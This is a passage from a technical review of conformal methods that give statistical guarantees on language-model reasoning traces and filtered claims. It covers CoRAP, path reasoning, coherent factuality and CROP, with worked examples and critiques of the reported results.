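| 2 | 31 | Leaves the 8 lost cards in the total | −0.40 | 0.96 | No |
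| 3 | 33 | Counts 64 fire and grass cards and 32 water cards | −0.55 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 4 | 42 | Counts 40 water cards out of 96 | −1.10 | 0.60 | No |
| 5 | 33 | Counts 30 water cards out of 90 | −0.70 | 0.93 | No |

Three of the five answers are correct, but only draw 3 has a valid trace. The user tests three settings on 20 calibration problems, including this one, with α = 0.4 and δ = 0.2. The last two columns give made-up failure counts for all 20 problems.

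| Setting | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | Draws kept for the card problem | Sets with no correct answer | Sets with no correct answer and valid trace together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.90 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Y | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.98 | 1, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Z | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.98 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 |

With setting X, the first draw meets every threshold, so the loop stops with a correct answer and a bad argument. Setting Y raises λ₃ to 0.98. The first draw still has the highest Q, but its A of 0.97 is now too low, so the loop continues to the fifth draw. The valid response appears, but it is excluded because its Q of −0.55 is below λ₁. Setting Z lowers λ₁ enough to include that response.

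With three settings, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most 0.2/3, or about 0.067. If the true failure rate were 40%, the probability of 4 or fewer failures in 20 problems would be 0.051, and the probability of 5 or fewer would be 0.126. A setting therefore passes if it has at most 4 failures, and only Z passes under the joint loss.

If the user had calibrated on answers alone, all three settings would have passed. The user would then have chosen X for its small sets, even though 9 of its 20 calibration sets had no correct answer with a valid trace.

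### What the guarantee rests on

The joint loss and Learn-then-Test make the guarantee valid. Learn-then-Test always needs independent draws, and the theorem also assumes that the sampling randomness is independent across problems. The theorem assumes nothing about Q, F or A, which could be random numbers. Poor scores would lead to larger sets or more abstention, but the guarantee would still hold.

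A is the model's own probability for the answer, and it will usually be high if the trace has just stated that answer, whether or not the argument is good. The "three types" response has the highest A in the example. Li, Zhao and Huai therefore seem to overstate what A shows when they describe it as a consistency check that the answer is grounded in the trace. A also affects only when sampling stops, and the loop checks it only for the response with the highest Q, so other responses in the set may have a very low A.

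Conformal Language Modeling would give the same kind of guarantee if its admission function required both a correct answer and a valid trace, so the important change in CoRAP is the loss. The answer score may help CoRAP's loop stop at a better time, but the paper's ablations, which vary δ, K and the calibration size, do not test the loop without it.

The set also does not show which response has the valid trace. Three of the four responses kept under setting Z answer 33, but only one of those three has a valid trace. If the admission function can run without a reference solution, the user can apply it to the finished set and discard the responses that fail. An admission function that compares traces with a reference solution cannot be used this way, because a new problem has none.

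Requiring a valid trace also lowers the maximum achievable coverage. Suppose each sample for a problem has a 30% chance of containing a correct answer and a 10% chance of containing one with a valid trace. If samples are independent, 16 of them have a 99.7% chance of including at least one correct answer, but only an 81.5% chance of including one with a valid trace.

### Tests on questions about images

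Li, Zhao and Huai tested CoRAP on two datasets. CLEVR-Math has arithmetic questions about pictures of simple 3D objects, and ScienceQA has school science questions with images. They used three models that read both images and text, LMM-R1 (3 billion parameters), R1-Onevision (7 billion) and LLaVA-CoT (11 billion). They averaged the results over eight trials, each with 1,500 calibration problems, 100 test problems and up to 16 samples per problem.

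In the main tests, the average loss stayed below the target. With LMM-R1 on CLEVR-Math at α = 0.4, the sets contained 2.76 responses on average, compared with 5.00 for the baseline. With R1-Onevision at α = 0.7, the averages were 1.175 and 2.575. ScienceQA seems harder for the method. In a test that varied δ, LMM-R1's sets averaged about 6.5 responses on ScienceQA and 2.8 on CLEVR-Math at δ = 0.2.

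The tests of validity used loose targets, with α from 0.3 to 0.8, so even the strictest target allowed 30% of sets to lack a correct answer with an admitted trace. The default δ of 0.2 is also loose. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether CoRAP can reach a 5% or 10% error rate with sets of a usable size.

The large calibration set lets the user test many settings with only a small reduction in the allowed failure rate. With 1,500 problems, α = 0.4 and δ = 0.2, a single setting passes if its observed failure rate is at most about 39%. If the user tests 1,000 settings with the Bonferroni correction, the limit falls to about 35%.

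The evidence that δ works as intended is limited. At δ = 0.2, the reported share of runs meeting the target was 0.875 on both datasets, with a standard error of 0.125. Those figures match seven successes in eight runs, which would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to over 99%. The test sets are also small. If the true failure rate is 40%, the rate measured on 100 problems has a standard error of about five percentage points.

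The calibration problems came from each dataset's training portion and the test problems from its test portion. This is fine if the dataset's creators split it at random, but the guarantee may fail if one portion is harder or if the model was trained on the calibration problems.

The comparison with the baseline is not very informative either. The baseline, *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is a method for deciding which multiple-choice questions to send to a reasoning model. Its prediction sets contain answer options, and its guarantee doesn't cover traces. It often exceeded the target rate for the joint loss, which it was not designed to control. Conformal Language Modeling with the joint loss would have been a better baseline.

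### When word overlap stands in for validity

The meaning of CoRAP's guarantee depends on V. In the experiments, V accepts a trace if its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference solution is above 0.2. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has ℓ words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2ℓ/(m + n).

Suppose the reference solution to the card problem is "James has 32 water cards. He has 34 grass cards. He has 96 cards in total. The chance is 32/96, or 33 percent." This solution has 24 words, counting each number as a word and ignoring symbols. The table gives scores for possible wordings of the three traces that reach 33.

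| Draw | Trace | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L | Admitted? | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | There are three types of cards, so the chance is 1/3, or 33 percent. | 7 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Fire and grass: 30 + 20 + 14 = 64. Water: 40 − 8 = 32, half as many. So one third. | 2 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 5 | James has 30 water cards. He has 34 grass cards. He has 90 cards in total. The chance is 30/90, or 33 percent. | 20 | 0.83 | Yes | No |

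The rule misjudges draws 1, 3 and 5. It accepts draw 5, which has false numbers in a familiar sentence pattern, and accepts draw 1 mostly because it ends with the same phrase as the reference. It rejects draw 3, which is correct but worded differently. With this rule, settings X and Y would both count as successes on the card problem.

The example is deliberately unfavourable, and overlap may separate good traces from bad ones better when solutions follow a standard format. But *ReCEval* (2023) had already argued that overlap measures are inadequate for chains of reasoning, though suitable for summaries and translations. CoRAP's experiments therefore show only that the method can control how often sets lack a correct answer with a sufficiently similar trace.

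Li, Zhao and Huai say that they chose the 0.2 cutoff empirically and that other verifiers can replace V. The theorem allows both, since its proof works for any fixed rule that returns 0 or 1. However, anyone who changes the rule must recalibrate, and the reported set sizes would no longer apply. A stricter rule rejects more responses, so it may require larger sets or make the target unreachable with 16 samples.

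A panel of language models is one possible replacement. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used one to mark defects in traces that the model nemotron-3-super wrote for problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Traces with correct answers had an average of 0.99 defects, including 0.17 fatal ones, while traces with wrong answers had an average of 4.86, including 2.31 fatal ones. Since correct-answer traces averaged 0.17 fatal defects, at most 17% of them had any, and a rule that rejects only traces with fatal defects would keep at least 83% of them. A rule that rejects traces with any defect could keep far fewer. As with any grader, the panel's mistakes would carry over into the guarantee.

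### Tracing coverage back to training examples

Li, Zhao and Huai also try to identify the training examples that make coverage possible. They start with a test problem on which CoRAP fails. A group of training examples has a value of 1 if CoRAP produces a successful set for that problem after training on the group, and 0 otherwise. Each example's Shapley value is its average contribution to this value when examples are added in random order. The method selects the examples with the highest estimated Shapley values, less a margin for sampling error, until the total reaches 1 − α. It then does the same for the individual reasoning steps in those examples. Full retraining would take too much compute, so the experiments approximate its effect with influence functions, which estimate how an example changes the model's parameters.

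On CLEVR-Math at α = 0.5, the selected examples were sufficient in 83% of cases for LMM-R1 and in all cases for R1-Onevision, while randomly selected examples were never sufficient. For individual steps, the success rates were 87.5% for LMM-R1 and 75% for R1-Onevision.

The theorem behind this method relies on the strong assumption that removing a group of examples lowers the value by at most the sum of their Shapley values plus a constant ξ. Under this assumption, the error rate after training on the selected examples is at most α + ξ. Suppose two examples raise the value by 1 only when the model trains on both. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing either one lowers the value by 1, so ξ must be at least 0.5. If α is also 0.5, the bound on the error rate is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

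### Paths through a knowledge graph

Free text is hard to check, but some systems write their reasoning in a form that software can check against a known structure, such as a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a link labelled "director" from *Inception* to Christopher Nolan. A system can answer "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" by following that link and then one from Nolan to University College London (UCL). The path is the trace, and its last entity is the answer.

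Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, calibrate sets of such paths as follows:

1. A language model suggests types of link that might be relevant to the question.
2. A search extends paths one link at a time and keeps the 32 most promising at each stage. A small trained network scores the paths, with a bonus for links that resemble the suggestions. Lower scores are better.
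3. For each calibration question, the nonconformity score is the lowest score of any path that ends at a correct answer, or infinity if the search finds none.
4. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold. For a new question, the system returns every path that scores at or below it.

The exchangeable unit is the whole question, so links in the same path may depend on each other. An earlier method, UaG, calibrated each stage of the search separately. Its second-stage scores depended on the first-stage threshold, which depended on all the calibration questions, and this broke exchangeability. An early mistake could also make the answer unreachable, because a search that drops Nolan at the first stage can't reach UCL at the second.

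The table shows results for WebQSP, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, using 283 for calibration and 1,628 for testing.

| Target coverage | Conformal Path Reasoning: coverage | Average answers | UaG: coverage | Average answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 76.8% | 17.77 | 72.3% | 98.81 |
| 50% | 61.4% | 7.14 | 51.8% | 14.29 |
| 20% | 50.8% | 1.62 | 25.6% | 1.67 |

On a harder dataset with longer paths, Conformal Path Reasoning covered 50.2% of questions against a target of 40%, returning 8.35 answers on average. UaG covered 42.1% but returned about 120 answers.

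Coverage of 50.8% against a target of 20% is a warning sign. If the questions were exchangeable and no scores were tied, average coverage would be within 0.4 percentage points of the target, and it would vary between calibration sets of this size with a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points. An excess of 31 points suggests either many tied scores or calibration questions that are harder than the test questions. A difference in difficulty is plausible because the calibration questions came from the training portion of the dataset. If the calibration questions were easier instead, coverage would be pushed below the target.

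Lin and colleagues also combined the graphs for many questions into much larger ones. Coverage at the 70% target was 70.3%, with 27.45 answers on average. But the test graph had about 779,000 entities and the calibration graph about 245,000. The search therefore ran under different conditions in calibration and testing, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

Their theorem states that the set contains at least one "correct reasoning path" with probability at least 1 − α. A path counts as correct if it ends at a correct answer, so the guarantee is about answers. Every link in the path is a fact in the graph, which rules out invented facts, but nothing checks that the links match the question. If the question is where the director of *Inception* studied, a path could go from the film to Nolan, then to his birthplace, London, and then to UCL, a university in London. Each step is true and the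 answer is correct, but the path doesn't show that Nolan studied there. The scoring network's training even treats alternative paths to a correct answer as positive examples if they have the same length as the reference path. A guarantee about valid paths would require the nonconformity score to consider only paths whose links express what the question asks.

### Programs that a solver runs

A model can also write its reasoning as a program and leave the deduction to a solver. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (Kaur, McPheat and colleagues, 2025) applied Conformal Language Modeling to such programs. The problems came from StepGame, which describes the relative positions of objects and asks where one is in relation to another. Llama-3.1-8B translated each description into facts and rules, and the solver clingo worked out the answer. Each problem required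 the solver to combine between 1 and 15 relations.

The admission function accepts a program if clingo can parse it. The conformal guarantee therefore covers only whether a set contains a program with valid syntax. Kaur and colleagues measured answer accuracy separately, with 500 calibration problems and 200 test problems for each length. After calibration on problems with one to five relations, accuracy was 80.0% for one relation and 65.0% for five, compared with 45.0% and 28.5% for a single program from the same model. Part of this gain probably comes from having several attempts. On problems with 15 relations, far longer than any in the calibration set, accuracy was 0.5%.

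The syntax check can miss translation errors. In one case, the model translated "U is positioned above N and to the right" as a fact that U is above N, omitting "to the right". The program parses and runs but gives the wrong answer. The solver does ensure that the answer follows from the program and that the program produced it, which most written traces don't guarantee. The remaining risk is that the program misrepresents the problem.

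The StepGame problems have known answers, so the admission function could have required the solver's answer to be correct. The guarantee would then have covered answers as well as syntax. But a program with a wrong fact about an object that doesn't affect the answer could still pass. To guarantee a faithful translation, the admission function would also have to compare every fact with the description, which is feasible when software generates the problems.

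The checker that Puduppully and colleagues used for iGSM makes this kind of comparison. It verifies that a trace defines every quantity before using it, computes each quantity from the right inputs, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in the question. On the hardest problems, more than half of the invalid traces that reached correct answers passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong inputs. In one of their examples, two quantities both equal 21, so a trace that uses one in place of the other still reaches the right answer, and a parser or calculator would miss the error.

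Even this checker doesn't verify which operation combines the inputs, so a trace that adds where it should multiply can pass and end with a wrong answer. With the joint loss, that response would still fail because its answer is wrong. The checker also requires the complete structure of each problem, which is available for generated problems but rarely for the questions people ask.

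## Removing doubtful claims without breaking the argument

A system can delete the parts of a response most likely to be wrong and return the rest, instead of returning several responses. It then fails if a false claim remains in the text. An empty response would pass, so the share of claims kept matters as well as the error rate.

### Filtering claims one at a time

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the basic method, which they call conformal factuality:

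1. Use a language model to split each response into claims, short statements that a grader can check separately.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. For each calibration response, find the lowest safe threshold. A threshold is safe if, at that level and every higher one, all the claims that remain are true.
4. Take the kth smallest of these n thresholds as the cutoff, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
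5. Delete every claim in a new response that scores below the cutoff, and use a language model to merge the rest into a paragraph.

Suppose a calibration response has claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the claim at 0.5 is false. The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is just above 0.5, so the filter also deletes the true claim at 0.2. By the usual rank argument, the calibrated cutoff removes every false claim from a new response with probability at least 1 − α.

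Removing doubtful claims from a response is split conformal prediction in a different form. Deleting claims makes the response vaguer, and a vague response works like a large prediction set because it is compatible with many possibilities. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with many birthplaces, including the true one, Hodgenville, while "Lincoln was born in Louisville" is compatible with far fewer and rules Hodgenville out.

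Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked every claim themselves. For the better of their two practical scores, they generated five more responses and counted how many supported the claim. Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping about half of the claims. On MATH, it raised the share of error-free solutions by about 15 percentage points, while removing about 10% of the claims.

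Across 1,000 random splits of the 50 responses into calibration and test halves, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With only 25 responses in each half and no ties, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 7 points at α = 0.1 and 11 points at α = 0.2.

### How a deletion can leave a gap

The method assumes that a response is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct. That is reasonable for a biography, where the date of birth doesn't depend on the list of publications, but it fails for a derivation, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

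Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which John has physical therapy for six weeks, twice a week, for two hours at a time, at $125 an hour. The solution has four claims:

1. He went to therapy 6 × 2 = 12 times.
2. Each session cost 2 × 125 = $250.
3. So he paid 250 × 12 = $3,000.
4. The answer is 3000.

The claim-by-claim filter deleted claim 2 and kept the others. Everything left is true, but a reader cannot tell where the 250 came from.

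Coherent factuality requires each claim to be deducible from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it, which rules out keeping a claim after removing the support it needs. What counts as accepted knowledge depends on the question, since a proof that √2 is irrational cannot assume that fact. The definition doesn't require claims to be relevant, so a true but irrelevant claim would satisfy it.

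### Filtering with a dependency graph

To keep arguments intact, the filter needs a record of which claims rely on which. Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o draw a graph with one node per claim and an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. They instruct the model to include arrows even when the reasoning is wrong. A claim's ancestors are all the earlier claims it depends on, directly or through others, and a set of claims is ancestor-closed if it includes every ancestor of its members.

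The filter builds candidate sets from a risk score for each claim, where higher means more doubtful:

1. Take each claim's risk score in turn as a threshold, along with one threshold low enough to exclude everything.
2. At each threshold, select the claims with risk at or below it.
3. Go through the selected claims in order of dependence and delete any that lacks an ancestor.

A response with m claims yields at most m + 1 candidate sets, and each contains the one before it. For a calibration response, the tipping point r is the lowest threshold whose candidate set is not coherently factual, or infinity if there is none. The nonconformity score is 1 − r. If q is the kth smallest of these scores, with k as before, the cutoff is 1 − q, which equals the (n + 1 − k)th smallest tipping point. When n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 10th smallest. For a new response, the system returns the candidate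 set with the highest threshold strictly below the cutoff.

The following attempt at the Pokémon card problem wrongly adds the original 40 water cards to the total. The risk scores are made up.

| Claim | Text | Relies directly on | Risk | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | James has 40 − 8 = 32 water cards. | – | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | He has 20 + 14 = 34 grass cards. | – | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3 | He has 34 + 30 = 64 grass and fire cards. | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
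| 4 | He has 64 + 40 = 104 cards in total. | 3 | 0.6 | No |
| 5 | The chance is 32/104, or 30.77%. | 1, 4 | 0.5 | No |
| 6 | To the nearest percent, the chance is 31%. | 5 | 0.3 | No |

| Threshold | Claims at or below it | After deleting claims that lack an ancestor | Coherently factual? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | None | None | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1, 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1, 3, 6 | 1 | Yes |
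| 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| 0.6 | All | All | No |

The tipping point is 0.6. If this were a new response and the cutoff were 0.45, the system would use the threshold of 0.4 and return claims 1 to 3, which are correct and lead towards the answer but don't state it.

The risk score can also use the graph. In descendant weighting, a claim's risk is

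(1 − β) × its own risk + β × the median risk of its descendants,

with β = 0.5 in the experiments. The descendants are all the claims that depend on it. Claim 1 has claims 5 and 6 as descendants, with a median risk of 0.4, so its risk rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The false claim 4 has the same descendants, and its risk falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The weighting helps when a claim's consequences reveal something about the claim, but it can also make an error look safer.

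### Which bound needs an accurate graph

The theorem gives two bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the returned claims are coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound requires only exchangeability, as long as the system produces graphs the same way for calibration and new problems. Bad graphs produce bad candidate sets, but this also happens during calibration, where the bad sets lower the tipping points and make the cutoff stricter.

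The upper bound requires each graph to be accurate in two ways. If an ancestor-closed set can be arranged into a coherent argument, every order that respects the arrows must be coherent. If it cannot, adding claims must never make it coherent. The bound also assumes that tipping points don't tie and that every response contains an error. If only 4% of responses contain an error and α is 10%, the system can return everything and 96% of responses will be correct, which exceeds the bound.

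Suppose GPT-4o had omitted the arrow from claim 2 to claim 3. The set at threshold 0.2 would then be claims 1 and 3, which leaves the number 34 unexplained, so the tipping point would drop from 0.6 to 0.2. But at 0.4 claim 2 would return and the set would be coherent again. With a cutoff of 0.45, the calibration would count this response as a failure even though the system would return a sound set. Enough errors of this kind would push the actual rate above the upper bound, and the system would delete more than it needed to. Extra arrows are less harmful because they leave the upper bound intact if they create no cycles, though they can also cause unnecessary deletions.

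However, the lower bound is independent of the graph only if graders judge the candidate sets directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also use labels that take less work to collect. An annotator decides whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true, and a set passes if it is ancestor-closed and contains no claim marked wrong. If the graph lacked the arrow to claim 3, an annotator would mark that claim as true, and the set with claims 1 and 3 would pass despite the gap. Both bounds therefore depend on the graph when these labels are used for calibration.

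### Why repairing the argument afterwards misses the target

A simpler approach would be to run the claim-by-claim filter with its own calibrated cutoff, then delete any remaining claim that has lost an ancestor. If the graphs are good, the share of coherent results is at least the requested level, but often higher than necessary.

In the card example, the claim-by-claim filter first fails at a risk threshold of 0.3, which admits the false claim 6. The repair would delete claim 6 because claim 5 is missing, and the repaired text stays sound until the threshold reaches 0.6. The calibration doesn't include the repair, so it sets a cutoff for a filter that fails more often than the one in use. A user who asks for 90% might get 95% and lose correct claims as a result. If the graphs miss dependencies, the rate can instead fall below 90%, because the calibration doesn't check whether the remaining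 claims support each other.

In the experiments, repairing afterwards kept about as many claims as the graph-based filter at the same measured rate of coherent factuality. But it often overshot the requested rate, so it kept fewer claims than the filter when both were set to the same requested rate.

### Results on MATH and FELM

Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused the MATH problems and GPT-4 solutions from the earlier study, with a calibration set of 50. Human annotators labeled single claims in these solutions, which takes less work, and also judged whole sets of claims directly. When the team calibrated on the single-claim labels and tested on the direct judgments, the results stayed within both bounds. This suggests that GPT-4o's graphs were good enough for these short solutions.

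At 90% coherent factuality, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. A chain, in which every claim depends on all earlier ones, kept fewer claims at most error rates. The chain did better on FELM, which here consisted of reasoning word problems, probably because the solutions were more linear. FELM had only the labels that took less work to produce, and its results slightly missed the target, either because of those labels or because some graphs were wrong.

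Filtering reduces the number of wrong statements shown to a reader, but it can also remove the answer from a correct solution, even when it keeps most of the claims. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with claim-by-claim filtering. If 90% of outputs were error-free, about 58% of all problems ended with an error-free solution that included the answer, compared with about 72% of GPT-4's unfiltered solutions that were fully correct.

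Filtered text can also be the starting point for a new solution. The team gave GPT-4 the question and the remaining claims and asked it to complete the solution. They counted a completed solution as correct only if all its claims and reasoning were correct.

| α | Error rate before filtering | After completing coherently filtered text | After completing text filtered claim by claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
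| 0.05 | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 14% | 18.8% |

On 50 problems, the rates in the top row would correspond to about 5 and 13 errors. The difference is large for such a small sample, and it fits the idea that a model can build on an intact argument more easily than on one with gaps. But the conformal guarantee covers only the filtered claims, not the 10% error rate, because the model writes the new steps after the calibrated filter runs.

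The team also asked GPT-4o to judge whether filtered GPT-4 solutions contained errors, in cases where the two filters gave different results. It raised false alarms in 17% of cases and missed errors in 2% with coherent filtering, compared with 32% and 5% with claim-by-claim filtering. Intact arguments seem easier to check, at least for a language model.

### Where the graphs and labels come up short

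A language model generates the graphs, and their quality varies. Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared the first ten graphs from GPT-4o with graphs they built by hand. All ten met the definition of an accurate graph, and they differed from the hand-built ones by 1.8 edits on average. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Only four of ten graphs from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct met the definition, with an average of 10.7 edits. Some of Llama's graphs contained cycles, and the team replaced those with a plain chain.

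GPT-4o also struggled with longer outputs with many claims, which is a serious limitation for reasoning models. The MATH solutions had perhaps a dozen claims, while a trace of several thousand tokens can have hundreds, including abandoned attempts and corrections. Some text has no useful graph. For biographies, GPT-4o produced nonsensical graphs with cycles.

Graders also have to decide how large a step can be and still count as deducible. A professional mathematician may accept a step that a schoolchild could not follow, and arithmetic that is trivial in a proof may be the skill a homework problem is meant to test. The calibrated rate therefore holds for the standard the annotators used.

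Like correctness labels, the graph describes only the written argument, not how the model reached its answer. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats such graphs as part of the output and proposes ways to evaluate whether their arrows match the real dependencies of the task.

The share of claims kept varies greatly between studies. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coherent filter kept an average of 17% of claims on a question-answering dataset and left many responses empty. The paper's own method instead stops generation using a score for the whole graph. Wang, Shi and colleagues also suggest an alternative guarantee for users who mind omissions more than errors. With probability at least 1 − α, the output includes every true claim, but it may also include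 false ones.

### Learning a better risk score

The number of claims kept depends heavily on how well the score separates true claims from false ones. A score based on how often a claim recurs in other responses penalises correct but unusual methods. In one MATH solution with 12 correct claims, the model used Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. The formulas rarely appeared in the other samples, so the filter deleted all 12 claims at α = 0.06.

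Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, trained a score that kept 9 of the 12. The score is a logistic regression on 30 features of each claim, including recurrence, consistency with its ancestors and position in the graph. A small change in a score usually doesn't change which claims survive, so ordinary training has no signal. During training, they therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth one. Each claim has a probability of passing the threshold, and its chance of staying is a weighted geometric mean of its own probability and those of its ancestors. With equal weights, a claim at 0.9 with one ancestor at 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Training adjusts the score to keep as many true claims as possible. The original filter then uses the trained score with its hard cutoffs.

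The test used 202 MATH problems, with solutions from GPT-5-mini and labels from two annotators. The solutions had 7.3 claims on average, and 81% were fully correct.

| α | Claims kept, recurrence score | Claims kept, learned score | Coherently factual, recurrence score | Coherently factual, learned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 2.31 | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 5.99 | 89.7% | 89.6% |

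At α = 0.1, the recurrence score kept about 46% of the claims, compared with 80% in the original study, while the learned score kept about 82%. At α = 0.05, even the learned score kept less than a third. On 710 FELM problems, the learned score's gains were smaller, and the recurrence score kept more claims than the learned score for α between 0.06 and 0.08. The learned filter rejected every claim on MATH at α of 0.02 or below, which Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute to too few calibration problems with errors.

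Both learning and the graph seem to matter. Without the graph, a learned score kept fewer claims than a simple recurrence score. A standard classifier trained to label claims kept almost no claims at strict error rates, even when used in the graph-based filter.

About 60% of the learned score for one of the rescued claims in the Vieta solution came from the claim's position in the solution and how well it connected to other claims, neither of which shows that the claim is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the score may work less well on reasoning that is well structured but wrong. The guarantee would still hold after calibration on fresh problems of this kind, but the filter might delete far more claims.

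### Scores that follow errors through the argument

A checker that reads a whole solution may accept claim 5 in the card example because it follows from claim 4. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) avoids this by having a language model list the premises of each step and check the step against those premises alone. It then follows the links between steps to find those that are locally correct but depend on a faulty premise. This would flag claims 5 and 6 along with claim 4.

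*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allows for uncertainty about the premises. Its method, ARES, goes through a solution's claims in order. For each claim, a model estimates the probability that the premises support it, and ARES adds the claim to the premises with that probability. A claim's score is its average support over many runs.

Suppose claim 4 has a support of 0.1, so it becomes a premise in 10% of runs. If claim 5 has a support of 0.95 with claim 4 among the premises and 0.05 without it, its score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. A checker that accepted all the earlier claims would have given claim 5 a score of 0.95.

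ARES has its own guarantee, which differs from a conformal one. With at least ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) runs, where m is the number of claims the model derived, all the estimated scores are within ε of their true averages with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten claims, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 300 runs. The guarantee covers only the randomness in choosing premises. If the support model wrongly accepts a kind of algebra mistake, more runs will make the estimated score more precise but won't correct it. To limit the rate of actual errors, a user could use one minus the ARES score as the risk in the coherent filter and calibrate the filter on graded solutions.

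ARES did best on long synthetic chains in which errors spread, with an F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, of 90.3%. But on PRMBench, a set of reasoning chains with labelled errors, simply asking a language model to judge the whole chain worked about as well as ARES with GPT-4o-mini and better with Qwen3-4B.

Other work on claim filtering changes the calibration but does not address dependencies between claims. For example, *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses group-specific thresholds.

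### Correcting claims before filtering them

Deletion can only shorten a solution. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) extends the coherent filter to scientific text that a system corrects as it writes. The method, Scientific Feasibility Control, has two stages.

During generation, three checks each give every new claim a risk score. Fixed rules flag violations of physical laws, such as a claim that energy comes from nothing. A language model judges whether the claim follows from the verified text, and a third check compares the text with equations and images. The overall risk is the highest of the three weighted scores. If it exceeds a limit, the system discards the claim, keeps the verified claims before it and generates a new continuation from there.

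The system applies the coherent filter to the solution's dependency graph once the solution is complete. The filter can provide a valid guarantee because calibration problems go through the same correction process as new ones. The limit that triggers a rewrite must therefore be set before calibration and left unchanged, since changing it would change the solutions. Filtering last also closes the gap in the earlier completion experiment, where the model wrote new steps after filtering.

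Mo and colleagues prove their lower bound by treating the final graph as a deterministic function of the question and the solution. Their standard requires each claim to follow from earlier claims and to agree with scientific law. The second condition adds little to coherent factuality, because anything deducible from true claims is true.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the system reached 50.1% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4 and 49.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The share of scientifically valid output was 91.7%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4. At a 90% target, the filter kept about 80% of the claims. Annotators with physics PhDs provided the labels and agreed well with each other (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Each problem took an average of 53 seconds and about 16 checks.

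The evidence for the graph is weak. When Mo and colleagues removed the graph but kept the step-by-step correction and the scientific checks, accuracy on PhyX rose to 53.1% and validity to 92.1%. On MATH, the full system was right on 48.9% of problems and DeepSeek-R1 on 71.2%, so high validity came with many missing or wrong answers. The paper also gives two different accuracies for GPT-4 on PhyX (43.5% and 45.8%) and two accounts of how the graphs were made, one using Claude and the other using fixed templates. Correcting claims before calibration is a sound idea, but these results don't establish how much it improves on deletion alone.

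## Keeping only the reliable beginning of a trace

Filtering claims with a dependency graph requires a model to draw the graph, which becomes difficult for long traces. Cutting the trace at a single point requires no graph. A step can rely only on the question and on earlier steps, so the steps kept never depend on a removed step. However, the cut removes everything after it, including sound steps unrelated to the error.

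### How CROP places the cut

Cheung and colleagues developed CROP (Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes) for finished traces. It works as follows:

1. Give each step a risk score, where higher means more likely to be wrong.
2. For a threshold λ, keep all the steps before the first one that scores above λ.
3. Count a calibration trace as a failure if any kept step has an error label. This failure is called prefix contamination.
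4. Use conformal risk control to choose the largest λ for which (1 + failures)/(n + 1) is at most α.
5. Cut each new trace at that λ. If no λ qualifies, keep nothing.

Raising λ never shortens the kept prefix, so it never removes an error from it. The loss therefore never falls as λ rises, which conformal risk control requires. A trace's tipping point is the highest score among the steps up to and including its first error. Each trace contributes only this one number to the calibration, so dependence between its steps doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

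The GSM8K experiments used about 264 traces for calibration. At α = 0.05, the rule allows 12 failures, so λ goes just below the 13th smallest tipping point.

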